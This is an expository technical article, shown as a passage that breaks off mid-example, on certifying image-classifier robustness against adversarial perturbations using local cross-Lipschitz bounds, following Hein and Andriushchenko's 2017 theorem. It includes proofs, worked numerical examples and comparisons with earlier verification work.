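# Certifying classifier robustness with local Lipschitz bounds and linear approximation: the approach of Hein and Andriushchenko

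## Adversarial perturbations and what a certificate promises

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. A very small, deliberately chosen change to the picture can make an otherwise accurate classifier assign a different class. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported such changes for the best image classifiers of the day and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. A person comparing the two pictures usually sees no difference.

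Certification is the attempt to prove that no change to a given picture below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first such guarantees specific to the individual input. Roughly, they calculate the guaranteed size by dividing the winning class's lead over its rivals by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink near the input.

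### Scores and margins

The classifier receives an input x, a list of d numbers. For an image, these are the pixel brightnesses, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A score function f turns x into K scores f_1(x), …, f_K(x), one per class, also called logits. The classifier predicts the class c with the largest score (the "argmax").

Suppose a classifier gives a picture x the scores 7 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for ship, so it predicts cat. The margin of cat over dog, f_cat(x) − f_dog(x), is 2, and its margin over ship is 6. When no other class is specified, "the margin" means the smallest of these differences, here 2. A perturbation is a vector δ added to x, either by an attacker or as noise. The prediction stays cat as long as every margin is above zero at x + δ.

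Most experiments in this field use one of three public image collections. MNIST contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, so d = 784 and K = 10. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour photographs with three values per pixel, so d = 3,072, and it also has 10 classes. ImageNet images are usually cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, which gives d = 150,528, and the standard task has 1,000 classes.

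### The size of a perturbation

"Small" needs a definition, and the field uses three. The ℓ1 norm of δ is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. On an MNIST image they can disagree by a wide margin:

| Change to the image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
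| Sixteen pixels by 0.25 each | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.1 each | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget does best to change every pixel slightly, while one with an ℓ1 budget does best to change very few pixels by a large amount, in the extreme case only one. Minimal ℓ2 perturbations lie in between, and Hein and Andriushchenko describe them as more spread out but still localised.

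### Gradients and Lipschitz constants

The damage a perturbation of a given size can do depends on the norm that measures its size. Suppose the margin of cat over dog is a linear function g of two pixels with gradient (3, 4), so raising the first pixel by one unit raises g by 3, and raising the second by one unit raises it by 4. If the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is at most 1, the attacker can lower g by up to 5, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, by moving directly against the gradient. If its ℓ∞ norm is at most 1, the attacker can lower both pixels by one unit, and g falls by 7, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. If its ℓ1 norm is at most 1, the attacker does best to lower only the second pixel by one unit, and g falls by 4, the ℓ∞ norm of the gradient.

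So the norm that measures the gradient differs in general from the norm that measures the perturbation. It is the dual norm, ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and Hölder's inequality states the rule for any number of pixels:

|⟨∇g, δ⟩| ≤ ‖∇g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other.

Neural networks are not linear, so their gradient varies from point to point, and the gradient at x alone does not bound how far g can fall. The global Lipschitz constant of g provides a bound. It is the smallest L for which |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖_p for every pair of points. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, L equals the largest dual norm of the gradient over that domain. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this result for the ℓ2 case.

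A large margin is not evidence of robustness without a bound on the slope. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150.

The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity taken only over a ball of radius R around one input, and it can be much smaller than the global constant. For example, the margin at x might be 2 and change at a rate of at most 0.5 within distance 1 of x, but at a rate of 20 in a narrow zone between two classes farther away. The global constant of 20 guarantees a radius of 2/20 = 0.1, while the local constant of 0.5 guarantees the whole ball of radius 1. The quotient 2/0.5 is 4, but the guarantee stops at 1 because nothing is known about the slope outside the ball. Hein and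 Andriushchenko argue that this situation is typical for a good classifier, which ought to be nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them. The guarantee depends on differences of two scores, f_c − f_j, whose Lipschitz constants they call cross-Lipschitz constants. Such a difference can be nearly flat even when both scores are steep, because the scores may rise and fall together.

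### The minimal adversarial distance

The quantity everyone would like to know is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to max_{j≠c} f_j(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) and x + δ ∈ C.

The set C contains the admissible inputs, which for images are those with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The objective is easy to handle, but the first constraint makes the problem hard. The region where another class has the highest score can have almost any shape, so a descent method may stop at a local minimum instead of the nearest point in that region.

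ReLU networks show how hard this problem can be. A ReLU is the function max(0, z), the most common non-linear element of a neural network. It is either active (it passes z on) or inactive (it returns 0). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations of states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm to be fast on all of them. Approximation is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ1 distance, where n is the number of neurons. These are worst-case theorems, and a particular network may be easier.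 Still, when Weng and colleagues ran Katz's exact solver on toy MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, going from two layers to three raised the average time per image from 38 seconds to 11.6 hours.

One can bound the minimal adversarial distance from above and below at scale. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. If it finds one of size 0.08, the minimal distance is at most 0.08, so a successful attack gives an upper bound. A certificate proves that no perturbation smaller than a given size, the certified radius, changes the decision, so that radius is a lower bound.

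On the two-layer toy network, for ℓ∞ perturbations towards a randomly chosen target class, Weng and colleagues' better certificate averaged 0.031, the exact distance 0.078 and the best attack 0.081. The attack was close to the exact distance, while the certificate was less than half of it. For larger networks, the exact distance is impractical to compute, so only the gap between the certificate and the attack can be measured. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the certified bounds for MNIST networks without certificate-based training were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from attacks, on a sample of ten images.

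### Why testing against attacks was not enough

Failed attacks have been poor evidence of robustness in practice, even though attacks come very close to the truth on a toy network. An attack can fail because no adversarial perturbation of that size exists or because the search missed it. Most attacks follow the classifier's gradient, and a defence can make that gradient useless without moving the decision boundary any farther from the input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. As they point out, one working attack refutes a defence, so the defender has to rule out all of them.

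Researchers responded by designing attacks for the particular defence under test, but these tests could still overestimate robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had already been tested this way. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) concerns a recent family of defences for which the standard attacks still greatly overestimated robustness. Large commercial systems also remain vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled several vision-language models with small image perturbations, using only existing techniques.

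Some uncertified defences remain partly effective under attack. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on perturbed inputs, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues at an ℓ∞ size of 0.031. But 47% is an upper estimate, and a better attack could lower it. A valid certificate still holds when new attacks are developed, because it covers every perturbation within the radius.

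### Certified robust accuracy

To judge a whole classifier, researchers fix a size ε and report the certified robust accuracy (CRA), which is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the certified radius is at least ε. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, and 60 of these 90 have a certified radius of at least ε. Its CRA at ε is 60%. If an attack of size ε succeeds on 15 of the 90, the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%, because the remaining 15 images are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

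The definition must require correctness separately because a certificate does not guarantee it. As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong prediction stays wrong throughout the ball. The guarantee also covers only the chosen norm and radius. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 would not look like an attack, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 does not cover it.

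### Routes to a certificate, and the first global bound

Lipschitz constants are one of several ways to obtain certificates. Exact verification encodes the network and the allowed perturbations as a system of constraints, then uses a solver to find a counterexample or prove that none exists. Convex relaxation replaces the set of outputs that the perturbations can produce with a larger, convex set that is easier to search. Its proofs are valid, but it fails to certify some robust inputs. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions, which gives a radius that holds with high probability but not with certainty.

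The Lipschitz approach dates to the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples. A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. If the first layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L_1 and the second by at most L_2, the two together stretch them by at most L_1 · L_2. For a linear layer and the ℓ2 norm, the factor is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is its largest singular value. For a ReLU, the factor is 1. The product over all layers is a sound bound, meaning it is provably never below the network's true Lipschitz constant, so it is safe to divide a margin by it.

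Szegedy and colleagues computed the factors for AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and obtained 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product, leaving out the normalisation layers, is about 793,000, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of roughly 0.00001. They noted that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

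Much of the product's size comes from the way the bound is calculated. For example, if one layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a constant of 10 and the product is 100. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only when the direction that one layer stretches most feeds into the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the error compounds over successive layers. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that a network's constant can grow exponentially with its depth.

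Weng and colleagues found that on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average ℓ∞ radius certified using the product of the layers' norms fell from 0.00263 with two layers to 0.00007 with three and 0.00001 with four, while the perturbations that attacks found stayed between 0.12 and 0.15. Hein and Andriushchenko also divided the margin by a bound on the slope, but they bounded the slope only in a ball around the input. On networks with one hidden layer, their local slope bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

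## The 2017 theorem and its proof

For a single input x, Theorem 2.1 of Hein and Andriushchenko gives a radius within which no perturbation changes the prediction. It assumes only that each score f_j is continuously differentiable, which means that its gradient exists everywhere and varies without jumps. Let c be the class with the largest score at x, let ‖·‖_q be the dual of the norm that measures perturbations, and let B_p(x, R) be the ball of all points within distance R of x. Then the prediction remains c for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ α, where

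α = max_{R>0} min { min_{j≠c} [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / max_{y∈B_p(x,R)} ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_q , R }.

For a fixed radius R and rival class j, the maximum in the denominator is the steepest slope of the margin f_c − f_j anywhere in the ball. This is the local cross-Lipschitz constant, written L_j(R) here. Dividing the margin at x by L_j(R) gives the distance at which the margin would reach zero if it always fell at that rate. The formula takes the smallest of these quotients over all rivals, caps it at R, and maximizes the result over R.

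A class other than the runner-up can determine the certified radius. In the earlier example of the cat picture, the margin is 2 over dog and 6 over ship. Suppose the margin over dog has a slope of at most 1 everywhere, and the margin over ship a slope of at most 10. Closing the margin over dog then takes a perturbation of at least 2, but closing the margin over ship might take only 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.6. Dividing the smallest margin by the largest slope bound would also give a valid radius, but only 2/10 = 0.2.

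### The proof

The proof considers one rival class j at a time. The margin g = f_c − f_j is positive at x. If a perturbation δ makes f_j at least as large as f_c, then g(x + δ) ≤ 0. The goal is to find a lower bound on the norm of any such δ.

Move from x to x + δ in a straight line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in g is the integral of its rate of change along the way:

g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

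The left-hand side is at most zero, so the integral has to cancel the whole of g(x). By Hölder's inequality, each point of the path can contribute at most ‖∇g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p. It follows that

g(x) ≤ ‖δ‖_p · ∫₀¹ ‖∇g(x + tδ)‖_q dt,

and therefore

‖δ‖_p ≥ g(x) / ∫₀¹ ‖∇g(x + tδ)‖_q dt.

The denominator is now the average slope along the path. This is a fairly sharp bound, but it is not yet a certificate, because the path depends on δ and the attacker chooses δ. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore replace the average with the maximum over a ball of fixed radius R. If ‖δ‖_p ≤ R, the whole segment lies in the ball, its average slope is at most L_j(R), and δ must have a length of at least g(x)/L_j(R). If ‖δ‖_p > R, the segment leaves the ball and the slope bound no longer applies, but δ is then longer than R anyway. In both cases

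‖δ‖_p ≥ min { g(x)/L_j(R), R }.

An attack succeeds if the score of any other class j reaches that of the predicted class, so the smallest of these values over all j is a lower bound on the minimal adversarial distance. The argument holds for every R > 0, so choosing the R that gives the largest bound completes the proof.

A perturbation of length exactly α can produce a tie between c and another class, and the definition of the minimal adversarial distance counts a tie as a changed decision. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, state the guarantee with a strict inequality, ‖δ‖_p < α, which avoids this problem without changing the radius.

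### Why the radius stops at R: a worked example

Without the cap at R, the theorem would be false, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the margin be g(y) = 1 − y² and the input be y = 0.5, where the margin is 0.75. The margin reaches zero at y = 1, so the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.5. The slope at y has absolute value 2|y|, which is at most 2(0.5 + R) = 1 + 2R within distance R of the input.

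| R | Steepest slope within R | Margin divided by slope | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.625 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.469 | 0.3 |
| 0.411 | 1.823 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

For R = 0.1 the quotient is 0.625, which is more than the true distance because the slope bound of 1.2 covers only the points between 0.4 and 0.6, and the margin falls faster beyond them. The smaller of the quotient and R never exceeds the true distance.

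The table also shows why optimising over R helps. In a small ball the slope is gentle, so the quotient is large, but the guarantee cannot exceed R. As R grows, the ball includes steeper points and the quotient falls. The guarantee is largest when R equals the quotient, which here means R(1 + 2R) = 0.75, so R = (√7 − 1)/4, or about 0.411. For any continuously differentiable margin that is not constant, the same reasoning gives the equation α · L(α) = g(x), which has exactly one solution. Since the quotient never rises as R grows, a binary search finds this solution, and Hein and Andriushchenko use one in their experiments.

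On the interval [−1, 1], the global Lipschitz constant of g is 2, which certifies a radius of 0.75/2 = 0.375. On the whole real line, the slope of g is unbounded, so there is no global Lipschitz constant and no radius can be certified from one. The local constant does not depend on this choice of domain.

The radius of 0.411 falls 0.089 short of the true 0.5 because one step of the proof applies the steepest slope to the entire path. The slope rises steadily from 1 at y = 0.5 to 2 at y = 1, so it averages 1.5, and 0.75/1.5 = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues recover part of this loss by using a separate local constant for each distance. At distance s from the input the slope is at most L(s), so the margin can fall by at most ∫₀^r L(s) ds within distance r. In the example this integral is r + r², and r + r² = 0.75 gives r = 0.5, the true distance. The refined radius is never smaller than the original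 one, since the integral is at most r · L(r), but computing it requires bounding the slope at many radii instead of one.

The theorem can also underestimate the robust radius because it uses the size of the gradient but not its direction, so it counts steep places where the margin rises. Take the margin g(y) = e^(−y) at y = 0. It rises to the left, falls to the right and never reaches zero, so no perturbation changes the prediction. The steepest slope within distance R is e^R, so the theorem certifies only the radius that solves R · e^R = 1, about 0.567. The refinement raises the radius to ln 2, about 0.693, which is still finite.

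One of the conference reviewers of Hein and Andriushchenko's paper had found adversarial examples even where the norm of the gradient was small, and wondered whether ℓp distance was a poor measure of visual similarity. It may be, but the observation can be explained without that assumption, because a gradient that is small at x can be large a short distance away. For g(y) = 1 − 100y² at y = 0, the gradient is zero and the boundary is only 0.1 away. The theorem accounts for this by taking the maximum over the ball, and certifies a radius of about 0.071.

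### Exactness for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, f_j(x) = ⟨w_j, x⟩, the theorem loses nothing. The gradient of f_c − f_j is w_c − w_j at every point, so the denominator does not depend on R. The defender can choose R as large as necessary, the cap drops out, and the radius becomes

α = min_{j≠c} ⟨w_c − w_j, x⟩ / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q.

For the ℓ2 norm this is the familiar distance from a point to the nearest of several hyperplanes. The radius is exact for the other norms as well, because some perturbation always turns Hölder's inequality into an equality. Consider again a margin of 2 with the gradient (3, 4):

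| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of the gradient | Radius | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 0.286 | (−0.286, −0.286) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

Each perturbation in the last column has exactly the certified length and lowers the margin by 2, so a larger certified radius would be wrong, and no general formula that uses only the margin and the local slope can improve on the theorem.

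For images, the theorem's radius is exact only if the perturbed image is still valid. If the second pixel has a value of 0.1, an attacker cannot lower it by 0.5. The radius is still a valid lower bound, since the restriction only removes options from the attacker, but the true distance may be larger. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that one can take the maximum over only the valid images in the ball. The same proof works because the set of valid images is convex, so the straight line between two valid images contains only valid images.

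### The slope of a difference

Szegedy and colleagues bounded the slope of the network's whole output, and *Parseval Networks* likewise sought to keep such constants small. One can obtain a valid denominator from the slopes of the separate scores, because the triangle inequality gives

‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_q ≤ ‖∇f_c(y)‖_q + ‖∇f_j(y)‖_q.

If every score has a small slope, so does every difference between two scores. Hein and Andriushchenko stress that the converse does not hold, and the slope of a difference can be far smaller than the sum of the two scores' slopes. Suppose that throughout the region of interest, the score for cat has the gradient (30, 40) and the score for dog has the gradient (27, 36). The gradients have ℓ2 norms of 50 and 45, which add up to 95, but their difference is (3, 4), with norm 5. A margin of 2 therefore certifies a radius of 0.4 with the slope of the difference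 and about 0.021 with the sum.

The difference between class scores is the right quantity because the prediction depends only on such differences. Adding the same function h(x) to all the scores leaves every comparison between two classes unchanged, however steep h is. The cross-Lipschitz constant is also unchanged, since h cancels in the subtraction, but the sum of the separate slopes can grow without limit. Multiplying all scores by 100 does not affect the prediction either, and because the margin and its slope both grow by a factor of 100, the radius stays the same.

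### Flat near the data, steep between the classes

Hein and Andriushchenko's main objection to global constants is that a good classifier is steep only where two classes meet. The margin g(y) = tanh(ky) has this shape, and the parameter k sets how sharp the switch is. Its decision boundary lies at y = 0. For an input at y = 1, the true distance is 1 for every k, and the two kinds of constant certify the following radii:

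| k | Steepest slope anywhere | Radius from the global constant | Radius from the local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

As the transition becomes sharper, the global radius shrinks towards zero and the local radius approaches the true distance. The classifier makes the same decisions in all three rows, so the difference comes entirely from the certificate.

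The first row shows that the objection does not apply to every classifier. Suppose the margin is m at one input and −m at another input at distance D. The margin must fall by 2m between them, so the global constant L is at least 2m/D, and the radius m/L is at most D/2. The radius reaches D/2 only if the margin falls at a constant rate along the line between the inputs. A global constant can thus give a good certificate, but only for a classifier that spreads the fall in margin over the whole distance. Standard training does not optimize for this property, although researchers later trained networks to have it and defended global constants on that basis.

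Global constants also have a practical advantage, which Hein and Andriushchenko concede. One computation serves all inputs, and each certificate then takes a single division. A local constant requires a new maximisation for every input and for every radius that the binary search tries. The theorem does not provide a method for this maximisation. Any upper bound on L_j(R) can be used instead, but the certified radius will be smaller.

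### A shorter proof and the extension to ReLU networks

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derived the same bound in a few lines. They start from the assumption that g is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, so that |g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖_p. This implies

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖_p,

and the right-hand side is not negative as long as ‖δ‖_p ≤ g(x)/L. Taking the smallest quotient over all rivals finishes the proof. In one dimension the picture is a double cone. Two lines with slopes L and −L pass through the point (x, g(x)), the graph of g has to stay between them, and the lower line meets zero at distance g(x)/L.

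If L is a global Lipschitz constant, the certified radius is g(x)/L. If L is valid only in a ball of radius R, the argument covers only perturbations that stay in the ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of g(x)/L and R. This is the 2017 bound for a fixed R. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, so its bound uses the quotient for that class instead of the minimum over all wrong classes.

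Weng and colleagues describe their proof as simpler because it avoids the mean value theorem and Hölder's inequality. This is true of the proof itself, but they still need an earlier lemma to show that the largest dual norm of the gradient is a Lipschitz constant, and that lemma uses the integral and Hölder's inequality. The main advantage of the short proof is that it does not use the gradient, so it also covers functions that are not differentiable everywhere.

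ReLU networks are the most important case. The function max(0, z) has a kink at z = 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so a ReLU network does not satisfy the assumption of Theorem 2.1. Hein and Andriushchenko avoided the problem in their experiments by using a smooth approximation of the ReLU. Weng and colleagues instead replaced the gradient with the one-sided directional derivative,

D⁺g(y; d) = lim_{t→0⁺} [g(y + td) − g(y)] / t,

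which is the rate at which g changes when one leaves y in the direction d. It exists at every point of a ReLU network, including the kinks. In place of the largest gradient norm they take the largest such rate over all points in the ball and all directions of length 1.

To prove that this number is a Lipschitz constant, they follow g along the straight line between two points. Each kink on the line occurs where some ReLU switches between active and inactive. A network has finitely many ReLUs and therefore finitely many combinations of states, so the line contains finitely many kinks. Between neighbouring kinks, g is differentiable along the line and changes by at most L times the length of that piece. Adding up the pieces gives a total change of at most L times the distance between the two points. The argument also covers a line that runs along a kink, because the slope in the line's direction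 still exists there even though the full gradient does not.

The effect of the cap at R is easier to see in such networks. Consider the margin g(y) = 2 − max(0, y) − 3·max(0, y − 1) at y = 0.5, where g = 1.5. The margin falls with slope 1 up to y = 1 and slope 4 after that, reaching zero at y = 1.25, a distance of 0.75. For balls of radius R up to 0.5, the local constant is 1 and the quotient is 1.5, so the certified radius is R. For any larger ball, the constant is 4 and the quotient drops to 0.375. The quotient therefore never equals R, and the best certified radius is 0.5, where the ball just touches the kink at y = 1. The global constant of 4 gives a certified radius of 0.375.

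### Was this the first guarantee for individual inputs?

Hein and Andriushchenko present their result as the first formal guarantee specific to an individual input. One reviewer for the conference that published the paper in December 2017 agreed, adding "to the best of my knowledge". The same reviewer checked the proof of Theorem 2.1 and found it correct, but did not check the proof of the bound on the denominator for kernel classifiers. The reviewer also complained that the experiments used very simple models on small datasets. The reviewer was right about the proof of Theorem 2.1, but the claim to be first does not hold in its broad form.

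The closest forerunner is *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016), although its purpose was to explain why networks perform well on data they have not seen. For this, Sokolić and colleagues needed a lower bound on the distance from each training example to the decision boundary. They integrated the Jacobian, the matrix of the gradients of all scores, along the line between two points. They then divided a multiple of the margin by the Jacobian's largest spectral norm near the example. This is essentially the argument of Theorem 2.1 for the ℓ2 norm.

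Their local bound was not computable, however, because they take the maximum over a neighbourhood whose radius is the true distance to the boundary, which they acknowledge is unknown. Even if the distance were known, their bound could be smaller than Hein and Andriushchenko's. In the example g(y) = 1 − y², the neighbourhood reaches y = 1, where the slope is 2, so dividing the margin by that slope certifies 0.375 instead of 0.411. Hein and Andriushchenko fixed R in advance and capped the result, which makes it possible to evaluate the bound, and optimising over R makes it at least as large as the earlier one.

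Sokolić and colleagues also give a weaker version with the product of the layers' spectral norms in the denominator. It is computable and yields a separate radius for each example, though it relies on a global constant. The printed formula mistakenly multiplies the margin by √2 instead of dividing by it. For the classifier f(x) = x in two dimensions and the input (1, 0), the printed formula gives a radius of 1.41, but the decision boundary is only 0.71 away, which is exactly the radius that dividing gives.

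Exact verifiers present a more direct challenge. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (October 2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues defined an individual decision as safe if the class stays the same throughout a region around the image. Their tool reduces the region to a finite set of points, searches those points exhaustively, and works through the network layer by layer. Katz and colleagues object that such a proof depends on the finite set faithfully representing the continuous region. The objection is weaker for digital images, whose pixels take only 256 values, but the guarantee still needs an assumption that Theorem 2.1 does not.

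Katz and colleagues' solver has no such gap, and they released it in February 2017, three months before Hein and Andriushchenko's preprint. They tested it on a network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with five input variables and 300 ReLUs. At each of five test points, they checked whether any ℓ∞ perturbation of a given size could change the network's advice, trying five sizes from 0.01 to 0.1. For three of the points, the solver proved that no perturbation of size 0.1 or less could do so. For another, they placed the largest safe size between 0.025 and 0.05, and noted that a binary search could narrow this range as far as desired. These results are formal, input-specific lower bounds on the size of the perturbation an attacker needs. Hein and Andriushchenko do not cite this work or that of Huang and colleagues or Sokolić and colleagues.

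Not all verification work of that period anticipated the theorem. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) used integer programming to compute a single perturbation bound for all inputs that a network assigns to a class with sufficient confidence, so the bound describes the network rather than an individual image. Their experiments also allowed one other class to overtake the original, so the bounds computed there do not guarantee an unchanged prediction.

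Exact methods were slow. Katz and colleagues' solver needed about four hours for its slowest proof for perturbations of size 0.1, on a network with only five inputs. In September 2017, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* applied the same solver to ten MNIST images to find the exact minimal distance from each image to each of the nine other classes, but some searches ran out of time. By November, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, had a solver that was two to three orders of magnitude faster than the previous best. For one MNIST classifier and ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the samples and proved that none existed for the rest.

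A narrower claim to novelty still holds, because none of these earlier works gives an explicit local formula that covers any ℓp norm and any classifier with smooth scores and can be evaluated without a search. The verifiers handle particular kinds of neural network, while Theorem 2.1 also applies to kernel methods, which compare an input with stored training examples. Computing a number from the formula still requires a bound on the slope over the ball, which Hein and Andriushchenko derived only for kernel classifiers and networks with one hidden layer.

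## Computing the bound for kernel classifiers and one-hidden-layer networks

Theorem 2.1 divides the margin by the largest gradient norm in a ball, and computing that maximum exactly is usually infeasible. Zhang and colleagues cite a result of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that computing the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore use an upper bound on the maximum.

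Hein and Andriushchenko's bounds cover only the ℓ2 norm and, among kernel methods, only the Gaussian kernel. An ℓ2 radius also holds for ℓ1 perturbations, since ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ‖δ‖_1, but converting it to an ℓ∞ radius divides it by √d, where d is the input dimension. On MNIST, an ℓ2 radius of 1 gives a guaranteed ℓ∞ radius of only 1/28, or about 0.036.

### The gradient as a sum over pairs of units

A network with one hidden layer has U hidden units. Unit r forms a weighted sum ⟨u_r, x⟩ of the input and applies an activation function σ to it. Each class score is a weighted sum of the results:

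f_j(x) = Σ_r w_jr σ(⟨u_r, x⟩).

The activation function is the softplus, σ(z) = (1/κ) ln(1 + e^(κz)), a smooth approximation of the ReLU that gets closer to it as κ grows. The gap between the two is widest at z = 0, where it equals (ln 2)/κ, or about 0.07 for the κ = 10 used in the experiments. The softplus has slope σ′(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−κz)), the sigmoid function of κz. Luo and colleagues prove for κ = 1 that this slope increases with z and stays between 0 and 1, and rescaling z extends the result to every κ > 0.

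Let a_r = w_cr − w_jr be the difference between the two classes' output weights for unit r. The gradient of the margin is then

∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y) = Σ_r a_r σ′(⟨u_r, y⟩) u_r.

Each unit contributes a fixed vector a_r u_r, scaled by a slope between 0 and 1. The squared length of a sum of vectors is the sum of all their inner products, so

‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_2² = Σ_{r,m} β_rm σ′(⟨u_r, y⟩) σ′(⟨u_m, y⟩), with β_rm = a_r a_m ⟨u_r, u_m⟩.

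The coefficients β_rm depend only on the weights, so they can be computed once and reused for every input. Only the slopes depend on y. Units r and m push the gradient in similar directions when β_rm is positive and partly cancel when it is negative.

### Proposition 2.2

Within distance R of x, the weighted sum ⟨u_r, y⟩ can differ from ⟨u_r, x⟩ by at most R‖u_r‖_2, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Because σ′ is increasing, the slope of unit r lies between

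lo_r = σ′(⟨u_r, x⟩ − R‖u_r‖_2) and hi_r = σ′(⟨u_r, x⟩ + R‖u_r‖_2).

Both limits are exact for a single unit, which reaches them where the line through x in the direction u_r meets the surface of the ball. Proposition 2.2 inserts them into the double sum term by term. A term with a positive coefficient is largest when both slopes are as high as possible, and a term with a negative coefficient does the least to reduce the sum when both slopes are as low as possible. This gives

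L_j(R) ≤ [ Σ_{r,m} ( max(β_rm, 0) · hi_r hi_m + min(β_rm, 0) · lo_r lo_m ) ]^(1/2).

The proposition as printed assumes only that σ′ is increasing, but going from bounds on single slopes to bounds on their products also requires σ′ to be non-negative. A network with one unit, all weights equal to 1 and σ(z) = z²/2 gives a counterexample at the input x = −2. Within distance 1 of x, the slope σ′(z) = z runs from −3 to −1, so the largest gradient norm is 3, while the formula gives 1. The softplus avoids this problem because its slope is never negative. Zhang and colleagues state the non-negativity condition for their own method.

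### The search over R

When R = 0, the highest and lowest slopes coincide and the formula returns the exact gradient norm at x. As R grows, every hi_r rises and every lo_r falls, so the positive terms grow, the negative terms shrink in size, and the slope bound increases. Hein and Andriushchenko mistakenly write that the bound is "monotonically decreasing in R". The quotient of margin and bound does decrease, as the binary search requires.

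A binary search starts with an interval that contains the solution and tests its midpoint R. If the quotient is at least R for every rival class, the test certifies the ball of radius R and the search continues in the upper half. Otherwise it continues in the lower half. Twenty steps shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. Stopping early is safe because the lower end of the interval is always a certified radius. In a network with 1,024 hidden units, each test involves about a million pairs of hidden units per rival class.

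### Two units that cancel

A network with two hidden units shows what the term-by-term bound loses. Both units have input weights (1, 0), the differences of the output weights are 1 and −1, κ is 1, and a constant of 1 is added to the margin. The margin is then

g(y) = σ(y_1) − σ(y_1) + 1 = 1.

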